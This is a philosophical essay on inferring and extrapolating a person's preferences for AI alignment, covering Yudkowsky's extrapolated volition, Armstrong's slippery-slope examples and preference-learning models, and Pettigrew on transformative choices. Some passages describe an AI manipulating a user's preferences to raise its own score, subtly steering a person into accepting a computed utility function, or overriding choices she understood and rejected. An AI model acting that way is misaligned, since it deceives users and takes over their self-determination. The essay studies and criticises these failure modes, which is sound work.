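Distance is a condition on how gradual the change is, but not on how fast it happens. Fred can completely change his mind about the boxes in a second, and the distance is still short because one fact explains the change. Yudkowsky doesn't define "firm steps", but he seems to mean that each stage follows reliably from the last. This is closest to the sense of "gradual" in which each step has a justification that the person can accept before he takes it.

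What counts as a short distance may also depend on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would class Fred's rejection of the killing as short distance rather than medium. His regret after losing his hatred would seem as ordinary to them as his regret after opening an empty box.

Spread is a condition on whether the change is anticipable by the system. Fred himself needn't foresee anything. His wish to be a better person can increase spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to become may affect thousands of later decisions. It can also reduce it. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. (Yudkowsky adds that he intends no insult to Australia.)

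A wish can have a lot of spread and little distance, or the reverse. A student might be equally likely to become a doctor or a musician and find both easy to imagine. A system might instead confidently predict that she will end up with values she can't yet understand. Change can therefore be gradual but unforeseeable, or foreseeable but beyond what she could follow.

### A strong no and a weak yes

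Both conditions are matters of degree. As distance, muddle and spread increase, the extrapolated wish loses influence, but Yudkowsky wants its power to require an action to weaken much faster than its power to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason anyone can now understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify preventing them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Ruling out a few possible futures requires less influence than steering people into a particular one.

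Applied to one person, this suggests that a system could warn her against a purchase based on a fairly uncertain forecast of regret, but would need a much better forecast before buying something she hadn't asked for. The asymmetry makes most sense when stopping her keeps her options open, which it doesn't always do. If this year is someone's last chance to have a child, a system that stopped her because she might regret it would also be making an irreversible choice.

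When there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and either calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. If the future depends on decisions that people have yet to make, it should leave the options open and wait. So when the AI can't predict how people's preferences will change, it tracks them as they change.

It is unclear how firmly Yudkowsky held the rule about yes and no. By the time he published the paper, he had come to think his rules on coherence and influence might not belong in the AI's initial program. He left them in the paper to show that he was still working on the problem.

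Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for human helpers, who he says shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are too unreliable at extrapolation and have evolved too strong a tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He acknowledges that society recognizes some dangerous exceptions, such as parents and children.

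Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to AI. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous, then grants it after Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred that way and shooting him. But the example only supports refusing a deadly wish, not pursuing something for Fred that he has understood and rejected. The two reasons for limiting human helpers may also apply to AI systems. These systems can extrapolate badly, and makers who profit from changing what people want have a reason to build systems that interfere.

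### A guardian angel for each person

Yudkowsky considered giving each person an AI that acted only on that person's extrapolated volition, like a personal guardian angel. He thought this might be a good arrangement to end up with, but a bad one to start from. Humanity as a whole could later decide to give everyone a guardian angel. But if people started with separate guardian angels, the angels would have no way to rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistakes the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

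Yudkowsky also doubted that every individual's mind contains enough to extrapolate from. The idea that a baby should become an adult human comes from its parents and its genes, and isn't in the baby's own psychology at six months. Extrapolating only from the baby might produce a "super-infant". He had the same concern about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might lack the complexity to want what others would call rescue.

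Individuals may also be harder to predict than humanity as a whole, and a guardian angel can't rely on averages across people. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to something on reflection, without knowing whether any particular person would.

Yudkowsky later became much more cautious about the proposal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online article that he edited with others, recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. The article recommends that the first advanced AI carry out limited tasks instead. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that the proposal "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even if they had a long time to deliberate. By "baseline" he meant humans with unenhanced intelligence.

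Yudkowsky was responding to a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in one method of combining people's wishes. A small minority who genuinely wanted to harm everyone else could have demanded huge concessions in return for not doing so. A system that serves one person wouldn't have that problem, but his broader worry still applies. He fears that people who could miss a mistake like that, possibly including himself, aren't reliable enough to build such a system.

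For individuals, Arbital lists three main directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge along with some increase in self-control. Increasing self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. Watson put much the same question to Frankfurt.

### Seven Armstrongs and a hundred pills

It might seem safe to extrapolate as far as one likes if each step is small and the person taking it approves. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment, doesn't trust even his own extrapolated volition. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines a series of future selves:

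1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to value humans more than animals, and extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, so he includes all living things.
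5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear too, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 decides that there is beauty in everything, and values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world of stasis.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He gives the last version's values no credit for having developed from his own, pointing out that he could probably come to accept any values under torture.

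Some of these steps rest on bad arguments. Viruses may blur the boundary of life, but that doesn't make a rock as valuable as a dog. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that Yudkowsky's extrapolation would also make each version more intelligent, so Armstrong 5 should be better than Armstrong 1 at spotting such errors. That is a reasonable defence, but it relies on good reasoning at each step, which small steps don't guarantee.

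Yudkowsky joined the discussion with a short dialogue in which he tells a young AI that extrapolation shouldn't work like this, and the AI asks him to identify the first forbidden transition and state the general rule against it. Readers disagreed about which step that was. One chose the first step because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve what Armstrong values, while another chose the last because the earlier steps at least seem to have reasons behind them.

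The example also exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's scale of distance, which runs from wishes a person would readily accept to wishes he couldn't comprehend. Armstrong 1 understands Armstrong 7 perfectly well and finds his values abhorrent, and the scale has no obvious place for a wish that a person understands and rejects. Giving more weight to "stop" might not help enough, either. It would weaken Armstrong 7's plan to destroy all life, but his objections to animals eating each other and damaging rocks would keep more of their force, and a system that enforced enough of those objections could do enormous harm.

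Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, gives a simpler, numerical example. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to kill anyone, and Gandhi could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again. On reflection, he might be willing to take five pills but no more, because 95% is the lowest level at which he can be sure of keeping his pacifist ideals.

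Unfortunately, it isn't the original Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill. Suppose every version of Gandhi is comfortable with someone five percentage points less reluctant than himself, but no further. The offers then lead to this:

| Pills taken | Gandhi's remaining reluctance | Lowest level this Gandhi accepts | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | $0 |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | $5 million |
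| 10 | 90% | 85% | $10 million |
| 50 | 50% | 45% | $50 million |
| 95 | 5% | 0% | $95 million |
| 100 | 0% | – | $100 million |

Gandhi stays within his own limit at every stage, but the limit moves with him, so after *n* rounds of five pills he can be 5*n* points from where he started. Comparing each new Gandhi only with the previous one does not limit the total change.

The pill changes Gandhi's values without giving him any reason to change them, so it isn't a form of reflection, and the example is a weaker objection to extrapolation than it first looks. But he does have reasons for taking each pill. He goes wrong because each pill also changes the standard by which he judges the next one, and arguments can change people's standards too.

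The slide is also easy to predict. If the original Gandhi foresaw it and had no other way to prevent it, he would refuse the first pill and give up the money, much like the woman in Pettigrew's example who stays off social media because she knows she wouldn't leave after five minutes.

### Check, commit or grow up

An obvious remedy is to compare each stage with the original person, which would stop Gandhi after five pills. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a reader called nigerweiss suggested that an AI should treat any change to its model of someone's values as an action. It should predict everything the change would lead to, and go ahead only if the person would approve given their present values.

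As nigerweiss recognized, this would also prevent a lot of moral growth. A profoundly racist person would never accept a version of his values that wasn't racist. Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might welcome the end of slavery, but even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky still considered a check by a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

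nigerweiss proposed a compromise that limits extrapolation to two or three steps, after which the result could raise or lower the limit. A small fixed limit might prevent the worst outcomes. Letting the changed values raise it brings back Gandhi's problem, because 95%-Gandhi would also like a new limit.

Another reader, Carinthium, would let Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7 argue, and extrapolate only as far as Armstrong 1 was convinced. This is better than giving the original person a simple veto, because he has to hear the reasons first. When asked what would prevent Armstrong 7 from using hypnosis or clever manipulation, Carinthium replied that neither side could use methods the other would consider unfair if he knew all the facts. With that rule, the proposal resembles Christman's test, which asks whether a person would have resisted the process that changed her. The proposal can still leave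 a racist unconvinced, which Carinthium accepted.

Yudkowsky's later theory also starts from the original person. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, what is right for someone at a given moment depends on extrapolating the mind he has at that moment. If he took a pill that made him approve of murder, murder wouldn't become right. The theory also uses standards the person would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change his mind. A rotating spiral pattern that hacked his brain would not count as a valid argument. The distinction deals well with Gandhi's pill, which isn't an argument. Armstrong 7 had an argument for everything, so it is less clear that the distinction deals with his case.

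A different test came up in the discussion of *CEV*, another post by Armstrong. Heroin addiction seems to create a desire that protects itself. One could ask whether the addict's earlier self would have wanted to be rid of that desire, and whether the addict would be glad to have lost it if little else about him changed. The second question gives the right answer about Fred's hatred. It doesn't decide between the original Gandhi and the murderer, because the original would be horrified by the murderer and the murderer might be equally unimpressed by the original. The first question favours the original Gandhi, but it also favours the racist's earlier self.

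Alexander recommends committing to a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give a friend the things he valued most, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. At 95%, Gandhi would want to set a new limit at 90%, but he would still be bound by the old one. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. A Schelling point, in his sense, is an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line.

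Committing to a limit beforehand works well for Gandhi because he knows how much each pill will change him and learns nothing from taking it. People who reflect on their values don't know how much they will change, and they may discover that the old limit was a mistake, but the commitment still holds them to it. So it makes more sense to commit against giving in to a craving or taking a pill than against accepting an argument one hasn't heard.

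Others would accept the result of extrapolation if every step was sound. Lukas Gloor, commenting on Armstrong's post, compared Armstrong to an 18th-century white man who opposes rights for Black people because women might be next. Gloor thought Armstrong 1 shouldn't have a vote on the final result until he had gone through all the arguments. Another reader imagined children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and decide that growing up is a problem to solve.

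People need some reason to trust the process before they accept its result as growth, since torture also produces people who accept their new values. Armstrong suggested counting the process's possible endpoints. If trillions of moral starting points led to only a thousand endpoints, the results might depend more on the process than on the people. A reader replied that good procedures often reach the same answer from many starting points, which seems right. Almost everyone who carefully checks a sum gets the same total, and that isn't a reason to distrust arithmetic. But people have independent grounds for trusting arithmetic, and they would also need independent grounds for trusting a system that extrapolates values.

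I think Gloor is right that someone shouldn't reject a conclusion just because it shocks him.

But he can reasonably treat the shock as evidence that one of the steps was bad, especially if he can't check them all. Armstrong wanted his initial values to dominate in a large conflict, and he later developed his own method for combining a person's preferences and metapreferences.

### Predicting reflection without doing it

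A more basic objection is that the only way to find out what someone would conclude on reflection may be for her to do the thinking. Yudkowsky describes the ideal version of extrapolation as giving someone new knowledge, having her sit and think for a year, and seeing what opinions she holds after fifty more years of growing up. The AI has to estimate the result without putting her through any of this. If the objection is right, that estimate may be little more than a guess.

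Nancy Lebovitz raised a version of this objection in a comment on Armstrong's post. She argued that many of a person's values come from experience, and that there is a limit to how much anyone can extrapolate from experience they haven't had. She compared this to business plans, which have limited value because businesses discover new opportunities by doing the work.

There may not even be a single result to predict. Another reader pointed out that nobody can take in all the knowledge in the universe, so the AI has to choose what to tell the imagined person and in what order. Even if it told her only true stories, a hundred heartwarming ones might make her care more about others, and a hundred about people mistreating each other might make her care less.

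For cases like this, Arbital suggests that a helper should extrapolate less when the result depends too much on how the reflection goes. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. But if the answer varied greatly with how someone explained this to her, the helper should do something simpler, such as giving her whichever topping she would pick from all three.

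A detailed enough simulation might avoid some of the guesswork, but it might then be a person, who would have to live through the years of reflection. Yudkowsky accepts that avoiding such simulations could limit how accurately an AI can predict individuals. Quantum events rule out perfect prediction anyway. He therefore relies on general features of the outcome that an AI can predict with reasonable confidence, not on every detail of someone's future thoughts.

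That is enough for many purposes. Fred's friend can know that he would want box B without simulating him, just as a teacher can predict that a pupil will correct an obvious mistake without knowing what else she will think about that afternoon. The objection is much stronger when the person would need new experiences, or when small differences in what she learned would change what she ended up wanting. It is therefore a bigger problem for a guardian angel that plans her life than for an assistant that finds the right box.

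Even an accurate prediction might not give the system permission to act. One reader of Armstrong's post argued that developing one's own values is an essential part of being a person, which people can get help with but can't entirely outsource. Yudkowsky partly shares this concern. He denies that an extrapolated volition has any moral authority over people, and thinks they should invent their own philosophies. If people came to rely on consulting their extrapolated volitions about what to think, an AI that extrapolated their thinking might find only that they would consult their volitions.

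For this reason, he didn't want the AI to argue with people or even show them its reasoning. This is awkward for a system that serves one person, because if it acts on her predicted preferences without explaining them, she can't hear the argument and disagree, as Fred can with a friend. But explaining them may change what she goes on to want, as happened when Armstrong saw where greater altruism might lead him and resolved to change the path. An assistant can avoid much of the problem by aiming only at conclusions the person could reach with a little more thought, and by showing her the relevant facts, as Fred's friend does when he opens both boxes.

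## The procrastinator: Armstrong's models of metapreferences

Nora is writing a thesis. When the next deadline is weeks away, she watches television in the evenings, and on the night before it she writes until dawn. She says she hates working like this and wants to start earlier. Her friends would call it procrastination, meaning that she prefers to write and something gets in the way. But someone who saw only her behaviour could just as easily conclude that she likes television when there is time to spare and likes writing in a panic.

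Stuart Armstrong, whose imagined future selves ended up wanting to destroy all life, has worked on this problem for years. Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires includes no method for identifying someone's higher-order desires, and Armstrong wants AI systems to learn them from evidence. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he lists cases that a system can't easily model as true preferences plus random noise. Procrastination comes first, and the list also includes people who are prejudiced and wish they weren't, and young people who don't want the preferences they should expect to have in old age.

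### Five Noras

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. Her planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, π, a complete list of what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her good sense and biases. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π.

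Nora's policy has two entries, television on early evenings and writing on the last night. At least five pairs fit it:

| Nora is... | Early: television | Early: writing | Last night: television | Last night: writing | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the highest number |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the option with the lowest number |
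| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows her habits, whatever the numbers are |
| A procrastinator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the easier option until the last night, then the highest number |
| A procrastinator in reverse | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the easier option until the last night, then the lowest number |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. A post on the same result, *humans have no values*, also lists a plausible pair and its negation, which correspond to the last two rows here.

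An assistant would treat these women differently. It would leave the rational Nora to her television, but take away the anti-rational Nora's remote control on the early evenings and her laptop on the last night. It would have no reason to do anything for the indifferent Nora. It would help the procrastinator start sooner and help her reversed twin avoid writing altogether.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. So nothing Nora does can rule out any account of what she wants. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because they assume the system already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations she hasn't faced. Asking her wouldn't help either, because her answer is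 more behaviour, and the system has to decide whether to believe it.

The system also can't protect her by choosing a cautious compromise. The paper uses a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and the best achievable. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

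When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest, and one might expect this to dispose of the anti-rational Nora. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a thing. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can work out the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
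2. A programmer who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with very little extra code. For the rational Nora, the program gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then picks the highest number. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. The procrastinator and her reversed twin are about equally simple, although they want opposite things.

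All this assumes a reasonable programming language, one in which such operations are short. Only someone who already knew the right pair could invent a language with a one-symbol name for it.

The paper also conjectures that the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and argues for this without proving it. A correct description of a person has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include such differences. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and an argument may change a person's mind about it.

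Nora's brain presumably does contain wants and some way of pursuing them, so the shortest explanation of her behaviour may have to include both. But that explanation might not mark where the wants stop and the planning starts, and if it did, the reversed version would still be nearly as short. So even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish between the last two rows of the table. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

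Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, introduced the result to readers of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* by asking whether machine learning could learn a person's biases and rewards at the same time. The answer was "Not without more assumptions." Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must already share some of them, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree. Economists make one when they treat choices as rational. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) consider this a poor assumption because irrelevant changes in the presentation of options can sway people.

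Another possible assumption is that it matters how a person reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and can lose only if he holds the two missing tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think she'll win because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think he'll win because he seems so confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean.

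### A bias is what she disowns

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes taking the missing assumption from the person herself. The system starts with her revealed preference, the reward function that her behaviour suggests, and corrects it with a bias term. Something counts as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level of her preferences.

Suppose Nora's early evenings suggest that television is worth 7 to her and writing 5, and that 4 of television's 7 points come from her dread of opening the draft. If she disowns the dread, television drops to 3 and the system should help her write. If she says that avoiding the draft is how she likes to live, the system subtracts nothing and television stays ahead. In Armstrong's model she is biased only in the first case, though a psychologist might say she was biased in both.

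Her own view of the dread justifies the correction, but the system can't tell from that view that the dread is worth 4 points rather than 1. If it were worth 1, television would still score higher. To find the number, the system needs a model of how she makes decisions, which it can't determine from her behaviour.

Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of metapreference. An unendorsed factor is something that influences a person's decisions although she doesn't want it to, such as a prejudice or a worry. A decision desideratum is a property she wants her decisions to have but which they lack, such as consistency from one day to the next. The two overlap, since Nora can say either that she doesn't want the distance of the deadline to affect her or that she wants to make the same choice on Monday as on Thursday.

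People can also have preferences about their metapreferences. Armstrong retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. The waitress comes back to say there is also cherry, and he replies that in that case he'll have the blueberry. Most people would like to avoid choosing this way, so they have a metapreference that adding an option they don't choose shouldn't change which of the others they choose.

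But suppose there are three pieces of cake left, and a guest takes the second-largest so as not to look greedy. If someone had already eaten the largest, the piece he took would have been the biggest on the plate, and he would have chosen the smallest instead. He breaks the same rule as Morgenbesser, but for a good reason. A third-order preference can handle this by favoring his polite choice over his general wish for consistency. A system that stopped at second-order preferences would treat his polite choice as a mistake and correct it.

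In this early model, higher levels always take precedence. Armstrong admits that some weighting might be better, since Nora may want to stop procrastinating, but not if she would lose too much of her imagination. He doesn't know how to set the weights, so he lets a third-order preference for imagination overrule part of the second-order one. He also stops at the fourth level, because an endless series of levels might never converge on an answer.

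### Learning from last year

So far the system has only tried to find out what Nora wants. A system that can also influence her may do better by its own measure if it changes what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen even if she is fully rational and the system is nearly certain of her preferences.

Suppose the system is 99% sure that what matters is what Nora wanted before it interfered, and 1% sure that whatever it makes her want is what she really wants. If it leaves her alone, the result is worth 60 on either view. It could instead give her a new craving that is very easy to satisfy. That result would be worth 59.5 by her old preferences and 200 by her new ones. The expected value of interfering is 0.99 × 59.5 + 0.01 × 200, or about 60.9, so the system interferes. If Nora is irrational, it has even more to gain, because it could raise its score just by taking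 over her decisions. The authors note that their mathematics does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

Armstrong's remedy in *Learning (meta-)preferences* is to have the system try to infer what the person's reward function *was*, using only data it can't influence, such as her behaviour over the last year. Giving Nora a craving today wouldn't change what she did last year, so the system would gain nothing by it.

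This protects her from one kind of manipulation, but only by making the system's information out of date. If Nora stopped caring about her subject in March and gave up the thesis, the system would still be waking her to write in June. The method works only if her preferences haven't changed much since the data ended. It doesn't matter how quickly they changed or whether anyone foresaw it. A system that learned from last week's data would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would have been able to influence that data.

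The system also has to infer Nora's metapreferences from the data, and people don't often state them. Armstrong suggests using the ones she would have endorsed during that year if someone had asked. But the system chooses the question, so it can influence her answer even though it can't change what happened that year. Nora might well have said yes to "Would you like to stop wasting your evenings?" and no to "Would you like to give up the only hours when nobody wants anything from you?", although both questions are about the same television.

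### Adding up partial preferences

In 2019, Armstrong set out a research agenda for combining one person's preferences into a single utility function. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode about the agenda, the AI would do most of the inference, but people would have to supply the right assumptions and the method for combining the preferences.

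The main assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models, so finding them is similar to looking inside Alice's program. Someone has a partial preference when she imagines two situations that differ in one respect and labels one as better. Nora has several: she would rather have a finished chapter than an unfinished one, would rather see the end of this episode than turn it off, and would rather not be a person who leaves things until the last night. The last is about her identity, and Armstrong treats such preferences as more fragile than preferences about the world.

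The agenda then goes roughly like this:

1. The system collects the partial preferences that a person has, or would have if someone asked her a short hypothetical question. The questions must be short because a long one could talk her into an answer.
2. It gives each preference a weight for how strongly she holds it, and reduces the weight in extreme situations that are far from her experience.
3. It groups similar preferences together and extends them to cover outcomes she hasn't thought about.
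4. It uses her metapreferences to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them.
5. It adds up the results.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, describes the procedure as working from the top down, with each level of metapreferences changing how the system combines the levels below.

The weights address a worry about the earlier model, in which any metapreference beat any ordinary preference. Suppose Nora's wish to watch television tonight has a weight of 6 and her wish to get on with the thesis has a weight of 5. A strong metapreference against procrastinating might cut the first to 4, and the system would then help her write. A weak one might cut it only to 5.4, and she would watch television instead. Armstrong and three co-authors likewise say in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that a weak metapreference shouldn't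 automatically override a strong first-order preference. This partly answers Friedman's complaint that philosophers let higher-order attitudes judge lower-order ones but not the reverse.

Metapreferences can conflict too. Nora may want to be more disciplined and also more spontaneous. The system would weigh these against each other before applying them. If they were equal, they would cancel, and her preference for television would prevail by 6 to 5. That seems a strange way to decide, but Armstrong thinks few preferences are so opposed that no compromise exists. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games. Nora could probably satisfy both metapreferences with fixed writing hours on weekdays and no plans at weekends.

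Preferences that refer to themselves are harder. Almost everyone has at least a weak wish to reject values that someone else imposes on them, including a list of their "true" preferences worked out by a machine. If the system tells Nora what she really wants, she may reject the answer just because it came from the system. Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the list so that they feel it is theirs. He also wonders whether, if the result were safe enough, the AI should subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. One reader asked why the AI shouldn't simply let her change the result. I think the reader was right, because Nora's refusal is evidence that the system may have got something wrong, and manipulating her would destroy that evidence.

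Armstrong's approach involves less extrapolation than Yudkowsky's proposal. Armstrong would remove preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but he isn't looking for a philosophical ideal, and a bigot's utility function will be bigoted. The utility function represents a person's preferences at or around one moment. Averaging over a longer period would stop the system from taking Nora's momentary urges too seriously, but it would leave more room for drift and manipulation.

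### What would he want if he were poor?

A utility function has to cover situations the person has never been in. Consider a rich man and what he would want if he were poor. Armstrong distinguishes three things that this could mean:

- the judgement he would actually make if he were poor;
- his present judgement about what he would think if he were poor;
- a present judgement of that kind based on a factual mistake about what poverty is like.

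The system can discard the last, just as it would correct Fred's belief about which box holds the diamond. He doesn't have the first preference now and may never have it, which is a reason not to treat it as his real one, even though he would know far more about poverty by then. It also depends on how he becomes poor. He might want one thing after a medical bankruptcy, another after years of alcoholism and a third after a single bad investment. If the system could affect which of these happened, it could choose the preference that it would then have to satisfy.

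His present judgement is at least his own, and the system can't change it by making him poor. But the judgement may be wrong about what he would come to think, even if he has his facts right. If the system holds him to it, he may end up poor and angry that the system still follows the opinions he held when he was rich.

Armstrong doesn't choose between the first two. He wants a method that gives an acceptable result whichever one it favours. Where they disagree badly, he suggests the system might do better to avoid the situation. For example, someone might scan people's brains and create digital copies that resemble the originals but have lost a lot of detail. It is unclear whether such copies would have what people value about human life, so Armstrong would rather avoid a world full of them than work out what people's present preferences imply about it. A future with spaceships and today's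 morality could be much further away without raising this problem. The limit on extrapolation here is therefore whether a person's concepts still apply, which doesn't depend on how quickly the change comes. Avoiding such situations is advice for choosing between futures, so it doesn't help a man who has already lost his money.

This caution goes back to *Learning (meta-)preferences*, where Armstrong wanted extrapolation to stay close to the metapreferences people feel most strongly, in case the formal model had left out something important. He later made the failure of concepts his main subject. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that a car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change in how one describes the world, it may be unclear what to do.

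### Who chooses the conditions?

Philosophers often define a person's true interests as what she would want with full information, careful reasoning, no pressure and plenty of time. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Armstrong and their co-authors point out that these conditions are metapreferences. Someone who insists on them prefers the desires she has when calm and informed to those she has when excited. Other people may feel that their true preferences show in the more emotional parts of their lives. They aren't obviously wrong, and the paper cites a 2009 study by Lee, Amir and Ariely in which emotional decisions could be more consistent than unemotional ones.

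This threatens to make the method circular. The system needs Nora's metapreferences to decide which conditions count as good reflection, but it has to learn those metapreferences under some conditions. On Sunday morning, she says that she wants more discipline and that people should trust what they think when they are calm. On Tuesday night, halfway through a series, she says that her calm self is boring. Both times, she favours the state of mind she is in when she is speaking.

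Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses a related problem for AI systems that are supposed to learn their own ultimate goals. To learn a goal, a system has to adjust it by some standard of success, and that standard seems to be the real ultimate goal. He mentions Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. The AI can learn more about what the envelope says, but it never revises its goal of realizing those values. Petersen proposes blending many simpler goals into a complex one.

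Armstrong's agenda is closer to the envelope. It starts with a standard way of combining preferences, which the designers choose, and lets Nora's metapreferences modify it only in certain ways. This breaks the circle, but part of the answer then comes from the designers. Armstrong accepts this. He says the system constructs a person's utility function rather than discovering an existing one, and he hopes the arbitrary choices won't matter much. One could test that hope by starting from the Sunday Nora and the Tuesday Nora separately. If both starting points lead to the same advice about the thesis, the circle is harmless. If they don't, Nora hasn't settled the question, and the system should probably ask her about it on another day.

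Nora may also have preferences about how her preferences change, and Armstrong hopes that an AI could eventually use these to decide which changes to respect. She might approve an abrupt change in advance. Suppose a pill would remove her dread of the draft overnight, and she disowns the dread and knows what the pill does. Neither of Armstrong's models gives any reason to make her lose the dread slowly.

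Approving a process without knowing its result is riskier. Someone might say, "If I hear a convincing argument that something is good, I want to value it." Armstrong would accept this conditional metapreference only if a short piece of information, unlikely to manipulate her, could satisfy the condition. A person who wants to believe any long theory that sounds convincing has agreed to almost anything, since many incompatible theories can sound convincing. His rule therefore allows a single fact to change her mind in a minute but makes six months of patient persuasion suspect, even if each step is small and she has agreed to hear it.

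Armstrong isn't satisfied with gradual, completely foreseeable change either. Designers could schedule people's values to become a little less selfish every year. He says this feels like a cheat, because everyone already knows where the values will end up and is only getting there slowly. He would rather let values change within certain limits without fixing the result, although he hasn't worked out how to stop them from drifting at random. Nora might let her idea of a good thesis change while she works on it, but always insist on writing it herself.

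## Deciding to adopt a child: abrupt change that cannot be foreseen from inside

Nora can decide which parts of her idea of a good thesis she will let change, but someone thinking of becoming a parent has less control over how her values will change. When Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. As a parent, he would have less time for his friends and for other things he valued. But he had seen some friends and colleagues become parents and come to value time with their child above time with their friends, and he thought the same might well happen to him.

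Suppose Ines is in the position Pettigrew describes. She has a close group of friends and spends much of her free time helping to run an evening club for adults with cognitive disabilities. She prefers this life to being a parent, and would continue to prefer it if she stayed child-free. But she knows that if she adopted a child, she would come to love the child and prefer being a parent. A system that served her present preferences would help her stay child-free, while one that served the preferences she would have as a parent would help her adopt.

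### Three kinds of foresight

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discusses choices like this, which change the person who makes them and are hard or impossible to reverse. The person knows this when choosing, and they go on thinking of the option they turned down as a life they might have had. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts big decisions with drifting, in which people move step by step into a different life without noticing that they are making a big decision.

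L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know what being a parent is like until they become one, which gives Ines a further problem. Paul distinguishes two kinds of transformation. Tasting durian, a pungent Asian fruit, for the first time is an epistemic transformation, because it teaches a person what durian tastes like, though it probably doesn't change her values. A personal transformation changes her core preferences. Becoming a parent transforms a person in both ways, and Paul calls such experiences transformative.

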